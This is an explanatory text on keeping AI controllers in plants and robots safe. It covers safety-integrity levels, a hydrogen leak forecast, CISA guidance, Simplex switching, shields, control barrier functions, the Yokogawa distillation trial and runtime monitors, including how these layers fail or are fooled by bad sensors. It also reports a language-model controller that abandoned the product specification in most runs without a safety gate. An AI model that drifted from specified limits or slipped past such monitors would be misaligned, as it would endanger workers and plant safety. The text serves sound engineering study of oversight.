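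The operators see the forecast on a display. If the concentration is heading for the limit, the display also shows a recommended response, such as slower filling or more ventilation, and the operators decide whether to act. An input guard with hand-written rules checks for missing values, wrong formats and stuck readings. A separate monitor flags data unlike the training data. The shutdown uses conventional logic and triggers automatically at 4%, whatever the AI forecasts.

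Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the two models on 32 releases of hydrogen in a channel 5.8 metres long, 22 of them physical experiments and 10 simulations. The leak estimate was off by an average of 0.052 grams per second, for leaks of up to 1.27 grams per second. The second model's average error was 1.76 percentage points of hydrogen when it was given the true leak rate, and 2.49 points when it was given the estimated rate, as in real use.

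Flehmig and colleagues compare the first of these errors with the sensors' accuracy of about one point, which makes it look small, but an error of 2.49 points looks large against the 4% limit. Neither comparison shows how useful the warnings would be, because readings in the final test averaged about 10%, well above the limit. An operator needs to know how often the forecast stays below 4% when the real concentration is about to cross it, which can't be worked out from an average error.

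More troubling, the first model severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, where training data were scarce. The second model then forecasts too little hydrogen, so the display understates the danger most when the leak is largest. The forecast's uncertainty band offers limited help because it takes the leak rate as given, so a wrong rate shifts the whole band. In four held-out tests, the 95% band contained 99% of the readings, which is somewhat cautious. Disagreement among the seven networks is supposed to give a separate warning when the rate is wrong.

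The rest of the system exists only as a design. Nobody has yet built the input guard or the monitor, and no operators used the display. The channel is also much simpler than a ship's tank connection space. Flehmig and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They limit the AI to an advisory role because, they say, data-driven models can't reach the low failure rates that safety functions need.

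Flehmig and colleagues place their AI system at usage level D. That is hard to reconcile with the example in TR 5469, because the forecast's purpose is to reduce how often the shutdown has to act. Level C fits better, though one point in favour of level D is that a bad forecast doesn't make the shutdown itself any less likely to work. At level C, the developers would have to show that their models belong to class II, and the models could not keep learning in operation. Flehmig and colleagues list the ability to do so as one of the attractions of level D.

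### Advice for operators of critical infrastructure

In December 2025, cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries, led by the American agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published voluntary joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), maps AI uses onto the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into layers.

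| Plant level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pretrained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
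| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Workflow planning and data analysis, including by language models and AI agents |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these plants, because they can invent plausible but false information. Engineers are already proposing AI agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions in power systems, robotics and two other fields. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys these proposals and reports inadequate human oversight of the agents in all four fields.

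An AI system used high on the map can still reduce safety. Suppose a maintenance model at level 3 recommends testing the reactor's shutoff valve every two years instead of every year, and the plant agrees. For the valve assembly in The 61508 Association's tutorial, the average probability of failure on demand doubles from 0.0092 to 0.0184. The safety function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though no AI controls the valve.

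CISA advises plants to limit AI's active control of a process without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. Problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA also wants every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for when to switch. Plants should update their existing safety procedures to cover the new failure states AI introduces and how to bypass it.

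How much a human in the loop can do depends on the time available. An operator can approve a new temperature set point for the reactor every half hour, but not every small change in coolant flow. Nobody could approve the vehicle's braking in time to stop it from hitting the kneeling fitter. In fast processes, a person can set limits beforehand and respond to alarms, but automatic equipment has to do the rest.

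### Hidden dependence

Keeping the AI outside the safety function works only if the two are really separate. The hydrogen design shows how hard that is to achieve, because its AI works from copies of the shutdown's own sensor readings. Copying keeps the AI from interfering with the shutdown, but a false reading still reaches both.

Some round numbers show what this can cost. Suppose a serious leak occurs once in ten years, operators with a forecast fail to stop it one time in ten, and the shutdown fails one time in a hundred. If all this is independent, an unchecked leak occurs once in 10,000 years. Now suppose that sensors cause 18% of the shutdown's failures, as they did in The 61508 Association's example of a pressure trip, and that the same false readings keep the forecast calm. In those cases the operators never get a warning, and the frequency becomes

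0.1 × (0.0018 × 1 + 0.0082 × 0.1) ≈ 0.00026 per year,

or once in about 3,800 years. Flehmig and colleagues avoid this trap by requiring the shutdown to be good enough by itself. A plant falls into it later, if somebody counts the operators and their new display as an additional independent layer.

Even if the AI shares no parts with the trip, it can also reduce the safety margin by causing too many demands on it. Take the tutorial's reactor, which has a single valve assembly, tested once a year, and no other protection. With one demand every ten years, a runaway occurs about once in 1,100 years. Suppose a new AI controller causes a demand every month. The valve breaks 0.018 times a year, and a broken valve will nearly always face a demand before the next annual test, so a runaway now occurs about once in 60 years. Multiplying 12 demands by 0.0092, the valve's average probability of failure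 on demand, would overestimate the rate at 0.11 runaways a year, because each successful trip also proves that the valve still works.

Testing the valve twice as often would barely help, because the demands come sooner than the tests. This is why HSE switches to an hourly failure rate above one demand a year. An AI controller can raise the demand rate on a trip past that boundary even if nobody changes the trip. After introducing such a controller, a plant should therefore count the demands and compare them with the number in its safety calculation. It should also check how fast the temperature rises, because a controller that feeds the reactor more aggressively to improve yield might leave the emergency coolant less time to work than the trip's designers assumed.

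CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. False alarms add to their workload and distract them.

Showing operators a forecast can make the worst cases worse even while the average improves. In an invented example, operators miss 10% of leaks without a forecast. With one, they miss 2% when the forecast is right and 50% when it is wrong, because a reassuring display leads them not to act. If the forecast is wrong for 2% of moderate leaks and 30% of severe ones, operators miss about 3% of the moderate leaks and 16% of the severe ones. A model that underestimates large leaks could produce this pattern. Moderate leaks would probably be much more common, so the plant's overall miss rate would fall.

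Training can reduce the effect. The agencies suggest that staff practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, so their senses wouldn't help on the ship. Flehmig and colleagues want operators to help develop the system and to act when a forecast is uncertain instead of waiting. Acting early has little downside as long as the response is mild, such as more ventilation.

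### AI inside the safety function

The traditional answer has been to keep AI out of safety functions. *AI at work* (2021), a review of technical standards, found that a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI offered little for safety-critical functions beyond classic devices like light barriers, which stop a machine when something interrupts a beam. Fraunhofer IKS also says that AI functions cannot currently give the guarantees that safety requires. The case for this position is mostly about evidence. An engineer can test a temperature trip, calculate its failure rate and explain every line of its logic. The trip also protects the reactor from controller errors that nobody foresaw.

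But some hazards have no equivalent of the temperature limit. A person in a factory aisle isn't a quantity that a simple sensor can measure. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts AI perception into the safety chain for robots that work near people. The prototype runs two channels in parallel on low-cost processors and aims to meet Category 3 and performance level d of the machinery standard ISO 13849. Category 3 means that no single fault disables the safety function, and level d allows the same hourly rate of dangerous failures as SIL 2.

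Huang and colleagues describe the result as a path towards those targets. Two channels protect against a broken processor, but if both run the same model, neither will detect the kneeling fitter. Their system also uses a language model to translate written safety rules into conditions that a computer can check, so the language model doesn't have to decide on each stop. If it mistranslates a rule, however, the error is a systematic fault affecting every stop the rule governs.

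*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. Designers have traditionally kept unverifiable AI outputs out of the safety layer because an error in them could spread to verified functions. The paper proposes letting selected outputs in, provided the formal guarantees still hold. To find candidates, it traces how data flow between the AI's functions and sorts them into three groups: those that feed the function that the safety layer checks, those that depend on that function, and those that do neither. It then examines each group separately for new ways faults could spread.

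The scope that ISO and IEC have proposed for the guidance that will follow TR 5469 covers both AI within a safety function and conventional safety functions around an AI system. The companion volume of worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026.

The disagreement about the vehicle is narrower than it seems. A laser scanner at leg height can stop the vehicle for any object its beam hits, without AI. But it can't tell a person from a pallet, so it causes unwanted stops in a busy factory, and it may miss someone who leans into the aisle above its beam. A person detector could help with either problem, but the two uses carry very different risks.

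Suppose the scanner misses one person in 1,000 and the detector misses one in 100. If either device can stop the vehicle and their misses are independent, the vehicle fails to stop for one person in 100,000. Even a useless detector would leave the figure at one in 1,000, provided that the vehicle drives no faster because it has the detector. Adding the detector does cause more unnecessary stops. TR 5469 puts AI of this kind at level C, where it clearly adds risk reduction and its failure isn't critical.

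If the detector can cancel the scanner's stops whenever it detects only a pallet, production improves, but the vehicle stops for a person only if both devices work. It therefore fails to stop for a person about 1.1% of the time, eleven times as often as with the scanner alone. The detector is now at level A1, and the company needs all the hard-to-collect evidence about its failure rate.

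## How can a simple controller keep an AI controller within safe limits?

The AI controller may run the equipment as long as a simple, verified backup controller could still keep it safe. The backup takes over just before it could no longer do so. A laser scanner that stops a vehicle for any object in its beam is a crude version of this approach.

Capping the AI's commands is not enough to keep a process safe, though it would be easier, because the safety of a command depends on the state of the equipment at that moment. A coolant flow that is ample for a cool reactor can be far too little for a hot one. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents help to run a simulated chemical process, gives every set point a permitted range, but these ranges do not guarantee that the process itself stays within safe limits.

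Training the AI to respect limits isn't enough either. Many AI controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), process plants typically need limits to hold at every time step, during training as well as in operation. However, standard methods for learning under constraints mostly satisfy limits only on average, and only after training.

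### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment and for updating control software while it runs, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified (here the AI), a simple backup controller, and switching logic that selects one of them. In each control period, perhaps a tenth of a second, the following happens:

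1. The sensors measure the state of the equipment, such as the vehicle's speed and the free distance ahead.
2. The AI controller proposes a command.
3. The switching logic works out where the equipment could be at the end of the next control period, and checks whether the backup could still keep it safe from there.
4. If so, the AI's command goes to the motors. Otherwise the backup's command does.

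The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the equipment safe. It contains no dangerous states, and the equipment stays inside it once the backup takes control. The AI may act for one more period only if every command it could give would keep the equipment safe during that period and leave it inside the region at the end.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the equipment is in the recoverable region at the start of a control period. The AI acts only if the check shows that the equipment will still be in the region when the period ends. Otherwise the backup acts, which always keeps the equipment in the region. In both cases the next period also starts inside the region, so equipment that starts there stays there for as long as it runs.

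The safety argument holds even if the AI is badly trained or broken, so engineers have to verify only the backup, the switching logic and a model of the equipment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of runtime protection because realistic learned systems still can't be completely verified.

Designers can also have the switching logic check only the command the AI has just proposed, instead of every command it might give. This lets the AI work closer to the edge of the region, but the switching logic must then predict each command's effect correctly.

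### The vehicle's stopping distance

For the factory vehicle, the backup controller simply brakes. Suppose the vehicle travels at v = 2 m/s, the brakes take effect after a delay of t = 0.3 s, and they then slow it by a = 1 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

v·t + v² / (2a) = 2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 m.

The system must switch from the AI to the simple controller as soon as the free distance falls below 2.8 m. This is the 2.6 m needed to stop plus the 0.2 m the vehicle covers in one 0.1 s control period. If the threshold were 2.6 m, a check at 2.65 m would succeed and the AI would drive on for another period, leaving 2.45 m for a stop that takes 2.6 m.

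The 2.8 m threshold assumes that the AI cannot drive the vehicle faster than 2 m/s. If it could accelerate at 1 m/s² during the period, the vehicle would reach 2.1 m/s and the threshold would rise to about 3.04 m. A speed limiter outside the AI keeps the threshold at 2.8 m.

It also assumes that the obstacle stands still. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s covers another 3.84 m in the 2.4 seconds between the last successful check and standstill, which raises the threshold to about 6.6 m. A vehicle travelling at 1 m/s needs only about 3.1 m under the same assumptions.

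The reactor has no such simple formula. A backup might shut the feed and open the coolant valve fully, but the temperature alone doesn't show whether this would work. If the AI has overcooled the reactor, the reaction has slowed and unreacted feed has built up. The temperature looks safe, but the vessel contains enough unreacted feed for a runaway once the reaction picks up again. The recoverable region therefore has to limit unreacted feed as well as temperature, and the plant may have to estimate the amount of unreacted feed because it has no sensor for it.

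The reactor keeps its separate trip in any case. A backup controller that acts well below the trip's limit reduces demands on the trip, though the two are not independent if they share a temperature sensor.

Calculating the recoverable region is usually the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes switching conditions that engineers work out beforehand and that cover only the next control period. These conditions take very little computing time at runtime, but they are only as good as the mathematical description of the region, and they trigger the switch too early where that description is restrictive.

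In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the AI regains control once the system is safe and stable. If a vehicle returned control to the AI at 2.8 m, the same distance at which the simple controller takes over, it would switch back and forth between the two. Designers would therefore normally require a larger distance for returning control to the AI.

### Shields and control barrier functions

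A shield applies the same reasoning to equipment that engineers can describe with a finite list of states and actions. In a simple model, the aisle is divided into cells and the vehicle travels at zero, one or two cells per step. In each step, it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and then it moves. The state is the number of free cells ahead and the current speed.

To build the shield, the designer removes every state from which all actions lead to a collision. A vehicle with no free cell ahead and a speed of two is in such a state, because even braking moves it one cell forward. The designer then removes any state from which every action leads to a collision or a removed state, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. In this small example, only one state is removed.

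During operation, the shield blocks any action that leads to a crossed-out state. For example, a vehicle with two free cells and a speed of one may brake or keep its speed, but may not accelerate. If it accelerated, it wouldn't hit anything in that step, but it would use up both cells and be moving too fast to stop. The AI makes all other choices.

Shields are exact for the model they use, but the number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables. A reactor with ten variables, each divided into 20 levels, has about ten trillion states.

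Control barrier functions avoid the list of states. The designer chooses a function h of the state x that is zero or positive exactly where the equipment is safe, so the safe set is h(x) ≥ 0. The command must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the condition holds throughout, h never drops below h(0)·e^(−αt), which is never negative.

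The filter finds the permitted command u closest to the AI's command u_AI by minimising ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to the condition above. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for automated laboratories, calls this the principle of minimal intervention. If the AI's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the vehicle must always stay at least half a metre from a stationary obstacle. If d is the distance to the obstacle in metres, the designer sets h = d − 0.5. The distance shrinks at the vehicle's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α = 0.5 per second, a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s can keep that speed until the obstacle is 4.5 m away. From there, the filter gradually lowers the permitted speed, to 1 m/s at 2.5 m and 0.5 m/s at 1.5 m.

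The brakes limit how large the constant α can be. Following the speed limit in this example requires braking at α times the current speed, which is 1 m/s² at the start and less afterwards. The starting value is the most the brakes can deliver, ignoring their delay. With α = 1, the vehicle could drive freely until 2.5 m but would then have to brake at 2 m/s², twice its maximum. A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if a suitable command exists in every safe state.

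A Simplex switch with the same half-metre gap would leave the AI in full control until 3.3 m and then brake fully. The barrier function intervenes earlier but more gently, and the AI keeps partial control throughout. Of the three patterns in the ISO/IEC technical report, Simplex matches the non-AI backup, and a barrier function is closer to the supervisor.

### Experiments with and without the safety layer

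If the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the AI, a safety layer should also work with a poorly trained AI. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested this with an undertrained driving policy in four traffic scenarios. The filter reduced the average number of collisions with the road boundaries from between 7.0 and 28.6 per run, depending on the scenario, to zero in all four.

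The boundaries in that test were known in advance, but robot arms in cluttered workspaces have to find the hazard first, and the results are much more mixed. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, added a barrier filter to a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A camera tracks the moving hazard, and the filter encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and the hazard in a sixth. Twenty times a second, the filter makes the smallest change to the commanded movement that keeps the arm's ellipsoids apart from the hazard's. Each adjustment takes about two milliseconds.

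The table gives results from the simulated trials, which all included an object the arm was supposed to leave alone. A trial counted as a disturbance if the object moved more than 1 mm.

| Motion of the object | Disturbed, no filter | Disturbed, filter | Task completed, no filter | Task completed, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 21.2% | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| 50 mm, one way | 72.8% | 25.3% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
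| 300 mm, one way | 46.0% | 22.4% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| 300 mm, back and forth | 59.6% | 36.5% | 68.6% | 62.8% |
| Average of six conditions | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |

On average, the filter removed more than half of the disturbances with almost no drop in completed tasks. The share of trials in which the arm completed the task without disturbing the object rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. But in separate trials with stationary objects, a version of the filter without tracking made the arm more likely to avoid the object without finishing the task (21.9% of trials, up from 1.5%). On a small physical arm, the filter reduced contacts with the hazard from 11 of 16 trials to 3 of 16, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11.

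These results are good for a research robot, but they would not support a safety function. In simulation, the rate of actual contact fell from 53.9% to 13.2%, so about a quarter of the contacts remained. Even at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, a safety function may fail on at most one demand in ten.

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model set the purity targets of a simulated distillation column every five minutes, and ordinary controllers then adjusted the flows. Before each new target took effect, a gate copied the state of the column, simulated the next 30 minutes under that target and checked nine constraints, such as purity and liquid levels. If the simulation broke any of them, the gate used the last target it had accepted instead.

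Without the gate, the AI sometimes stopped maintaining the product specification altogether. At one operating point, the gate reduced the largest accumulated deviation from the specification in any run from 11.46 to 0.774, and the median from 6.40 to about 0.50. A conventional model-based controller without AI reached about 0.38. The gate prevented the worst results, but the gated AI still did worse than the conventional controller in this test.

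Rosenthal found the AI useful when the column had to reach a new target far from its normal operating point. When the AI had to hold the column steady against disturbances, the deviation was about ten times that of the conventional controller alone, even though the AI worked on top of the same controller. A plant could therefore use the AI only when the target changes. A one-line change to the prompt stopped the AI from abandoning the specification, which had happened in 6 of 10 runs. This fix takes much less work than the gate, but it protects only against a failure that somebody has already seen.

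### The Yokogawa trial

Industry put AI in direct control of a chemical process before most of this research appeared. In January and February 2022, the control-equipment maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning model run part of a distillation column in Japan continuously for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) described this as a world first. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Weather changes disturbed the column so much that conventional control had never managed two of its valves, so operators set them by hand.

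The companies gave the AI control in stages. The model learned on a simulator of the plant, and engineers compared its choices with past and live operating data. Operators then typed in the valve settings it proposed, and only after that stage the model moved the valves itself. The plant's existing interlocks, which block or stop an operation under unsafe conditions, stayed in place, and the team planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

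In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that they could stop the AI at any time and return to normal operation. Several operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether to stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. This arrangement is looser than Simplex because people decided when to switch. Normal operation for these two valves meant manual control, so the backup depended on operators who still knew how to run them by hand.

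JSR's rubber business, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in March 2023 after nearly a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems in that time and 40% lower steam use than under manual control. The AI holds the liquid level within 5% of its target, and the goal is 2%.

All these figures come from the companies, which did not publish how often the interlocks activated or how often operators stopped the AI. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence about rare failures, so the safety claim depends on the interlocks. Running for 840 hours without failure supports only a claim of less than one dangerous failure in 280 hours, and a full year without failure supports a claim of less than one in about 2,900 hours.

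Yokogawa later used the same algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control the removal of acid gases. The agents took over in three phases, and the plant again kept its own interlocks. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary results in which the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Yokogawa has since made AI functions a standard part of CENTUM, its plant control system, in a version on sale since 19 November 2026, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

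### Where the guarantee can fail

The induction is sound, but each step depends on physical components. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists drifting sensors, outdated estimates, communication delays, worn actuators and weak brakes among the faults that can turn an acceptable command into a dangerous movement.

The check can fail if the estimate of the state is wrong. If the vehicle's speed sensor reads 2.0 m/s when the true speed is 2.2, the vehicle needs about 3.1 m to stop, so switching at 2.8 m is too late. Designers can allow for known errors by adding the largest possible speed error to the measured speed and subtracting the largest possible distance error from the measured distance. This doesn't help if the sensors miss a person altogether, so perception needs separate monitors.

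Agarwal measured how often the arm disturbed an object when the filter had poor estimates of it. For an object that moved 300 mm away, this happened in 30.3% of trials when the filter used only the object's first position, and in 22.4% when the camera tracked it. Perfect knowledge of the object's shape and motion would have reduced this only to 18.4%, so the remaining disturbances must have other causes. Possible causes are that the filter left the elbow and upper arm uncovered, only approximated how the arm's joints move, and held each command fixed for a whole control period. In six of 624 trials, the system also identified the wrong object as the hazard and protected that object instead.

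The model of the equipment can be wrong too. In Rosenthal's experiment, the gate's predictions came from a copy of the simulation that stood in for the plant, so they were more accurate than they could be for any real plant, except that they assumed the feed would not change during the next 30 minutes. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deliberately introduced a mismatch between model and robot in its simulations. Without the filter, the robot's hand went more than 5 cm into its own torso. With it, a barrier function designed to tolerate such errors kept the hand and torso apart.

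A safety filter that doesn't fit the situation can make a system less safe than having no filter. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), 57.8% of a robot's runs in a transport task were safe without a filter. A learned filter that adapted during operation raised this to 80.2%, but one trained beforehand and left unchanged lowered it to 18.2%. Neither filter is the simple, verified component that Simplex calls for, and the result is a good argument for requiring one.

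The distance a vehicle travels during a delay is proportional to its speed, so at 2 m/s every extra tenth of a second adds 0.2 m. A large model can cause such delays by itself. Agarwal's policy took 177 milliseconds to produce each batch of ten commands, although the control period was 50 milliseconds, so the loop stalled between batches. In a Simplex design, the switching logic needs its own clock and must let the backup act whenever the AI's command arrives late.

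Weak actuators shrink the recoverable region even if the software stays the same. Suppose worn brakes slow the vehicle by only 0.7 m/s² and the free distance is just above 2.8 m at the last successful check. The vehicle travels 0.2 m before the next check and 0.6 m during the braking delay. That leaves 2 m for braking, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s. On the reactor, the AI may already have opened the coolant valve fully, so the backup cannot increase cooling. The switching rule therefore has to keep some of the valve's range in reserve.

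Finally, the backup, like the reactor trip, can sit idle for long periods with a hidden fault. If such faults arise ten times per million hours, the formula λT/2 gives an average probability of failure of about 4% with a yearly test and about 0.01% with a daily one. A short brake test at the start of each day therefore greatly reduces this risk. The switching logic needs the same care, since a fault there can leave a working backup unused.

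Some published designs have no verified backup. When Agarwal's filter finds no command that satisfies its conditions, it passes on the AI's original command, even though this may well be the most dangerous moment. Rosenthal's gate returns to the last accepted target, which was safe when accepted but may no longer be safe if the feed has changed. Stopping isn't always safe either, because a robot that is balancing or carrying a load can cause harm if it freezes.

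### The cost of caution

Critics say these layers are too cautious to be useful. Each assumption is conservative, and the margins add up. A vehicle that needs 6.6 m of free aisle to travel at 2 m/s will rarely reach that speed in a busy factory.

A safety filter can severely limit an AI controller's ability to do its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A filter that switched between the AI and a safe policy hardly let the arm lift the bag or move it along the table. A barrier filter allowed more movement, but it sometimes pushed the AI into situations unlike its training data, which made the AI less successful at the task.

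Rosenthal's gate intervened 590 times in a larger series of runs, and 534 of those interventions were because the product specification lay exactly on a safety limit. At one operating point, the gate blocked the first target even though the column was behaving well. The gate also corrected 318 harmful proposals, so many of the 534 interventions were useful. But a plant that sets its target on the limit will get constant interventions from any safety layer, however good its AI is.

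Defenders reply that the excess caution comes from how engineers describe the recoverable region. With an exact description, the switching logic blocks a command only if the backup could not recover from it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) came close to this with a simulated car. Its filter simulated what would happen after each proposed action and allowed the action if the car could still come to a stop. There were no safety violations with this filter, while a learned filter that directly estimated safety reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

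It is harder to judge whether a filter slows a robot too much. In *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026), a filtered arm moved back and forth between two points more than 25 times in under four minutes without touching the obstacles around it. The paper offers this as evidence that its filter is not overly conservative. Less than ten seconds per round trip sounds reasonable, but we would need the arm's speed without the filter to know how much the filter slowed it.

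Even an exact region depends on what the backup can do. Doubling the braking strength would reduce the vehicle's threshold for a stationary obstacle from 2.8 m to 1.8 m without changing the AI. Better cooperation between the controllers also helps. *Synergistic Simplex* cites an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller reduces unnecessary switches by passing some information to the complex one.

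The AI can also learn to stay away from the limits, depending on how it is trained. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained with a filter but no penalty for relying on it performed much worse when the filter was removed. A policy trained with both a filter and a penalty for unsafe commands still reached its goals without the filter. The policy trained without the penalty would be a poor choice for a plant because it would constantly trigger the safety layer.

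The fairest comparison is probably with a plant that has no safety layer, so it can't use the AI controller and runs on the simple one all the time. If the AI raises the reactor's yield by 4% and the backup is in control 5% of the time, the company still gains 3.8%. This assumes that a switch doesn't reduce yield beyond the time spent on the backup. If every switch upset the reaction for hours, a few unnecessary switches a week could wipe out the whole gain.

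## How can a plant tell at run time that its AI is wrong?

The Simplex switch and the barrier filters act on the readings and positions they receive, even when these are wrong. If the vehicle's person detector labels a kneeling fitter as a box, the switching logic responds as if no one were in the aisle and leaves the AI in control. Catching such errors requires a runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs, model behaviour or outputs during operation and triggers a response when it detects a problem.

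In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on one network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The 2,212 test images were synthetic and showed 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. Without a monitor, the network got 20.2% of the images wrong.

### Guarding the inputs

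An input guard checks data before they reach the model. Engineers write its rules by hand, requiring each value to be present, correctly formatted, recent, and within the sensor's measuring range. The timing check is easy to overlook. If a network fault keeps resending the last camera image, the detector receives a valid image of an aisle that was empty ten seconds ago but may not be empty now.

The thresholds come from engineering knowledge. The contents of a large reactor can't warm by 10 °C in a second, so a reading that jumps that fast is false. A healthy sensor's reading always has a little noise, even when the process is steady, so a guard can raise a stuck-sensor alarm if the reading hasn't changed at all for, say, 30 seconds.

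Guards can also compare sensors with each other. Suppose two thermometers in the reactor each have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 0.7 °C, so a limit of 2.1 °C will rarely cause a false alarm. If one thermometer starts to drift by 0.1 °C a day, the difference takes about three weeks to reach the limit, and the AI may act on the false reading until then. The guard also misses the drift if the thermometers drift together, for example after a faulty calibration.

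A related monitor checks whether the equipment is inside its operating envelope. Dario and colleagues used the aircraft's position and attitude, measured by sensors other than the camera, to reject every image taken outside the permitted approach path. This reduced the share of wrong results that got through from 20.2% to 15.6%, but the monitor also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, which made up 15.9% of the total. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such rules. However, the rules miss errors that occur under permitted conditions, for example when a fitter is kneeling in a well-lit aisle.

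### Detecting unfamiliar data

An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input lies from the training data. Process plants have used statistical versions for decades, and these can find unusual combinations of readings that a separate range check on each variable would miss. Suppose coolant flow and the heat it removes normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Flow 1.5 standard deviations above average is ordinary on its own, and so is heat removal 1.5 below average. When both happen at once, they differ by 3 standard deviations, although this difference normally has a standard deviation of only about 0.45. A fouled cooling jacket could produce such a reading. The detector's threshold is usually a score that only a small share of normal data exceeds, such as 0.1%.

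For camera images, Dario and colleagues measured brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges. Their monitor rejected any image with an extreme value on one of these measures compared with the training images. In the thickest simulated fog, it caught nearly all of the network's errors, but it also rejected images that the network had got right, and these made up two thirds of all images. Under a light frosted-glass blur, it caught only about a fifth of the errors. The monitor can make both kinds of mistake because the network can be right about a strange-looking image and wrong about an ordinary-looking one. The kneeling fitter probably wouldn't change the brightness or the amount of edges enough for the monitor to reject the image.

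Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on data from a real liquid-sodium test loop and from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The detectors learned from normal data only. Blakely then altered the recorded readings to imitate attacks, though several of the alterations resemble ordinary faults. The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each type flagged, with the threshold set so that 0.1% of normal samples caused a false alarm. The classical detectors are mostly statistical, and the two neural ones learn to reproduce or forecast normal data.

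| Disturbance | Real loop, classical | Real loop, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Growing sensor noise | 100% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Oscillating flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Old readings in place of new ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A company that chose a neural detector for its perfect score on simulated drift would have been badly misled. However, the rates count samples rather than events. At one sample every 30 seconds, a detector that flags 10% of an hour-long drift still raises 12 alarms. Other features of the study probably inflate the detectors' scores. The test data came from the same period as the training data, and Blakely chose the threshold from the test results, whereas a plant has to set it beforehand. Nearly all of the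 loop's record was also steady operation, so the results provide little evidence about start-ups.

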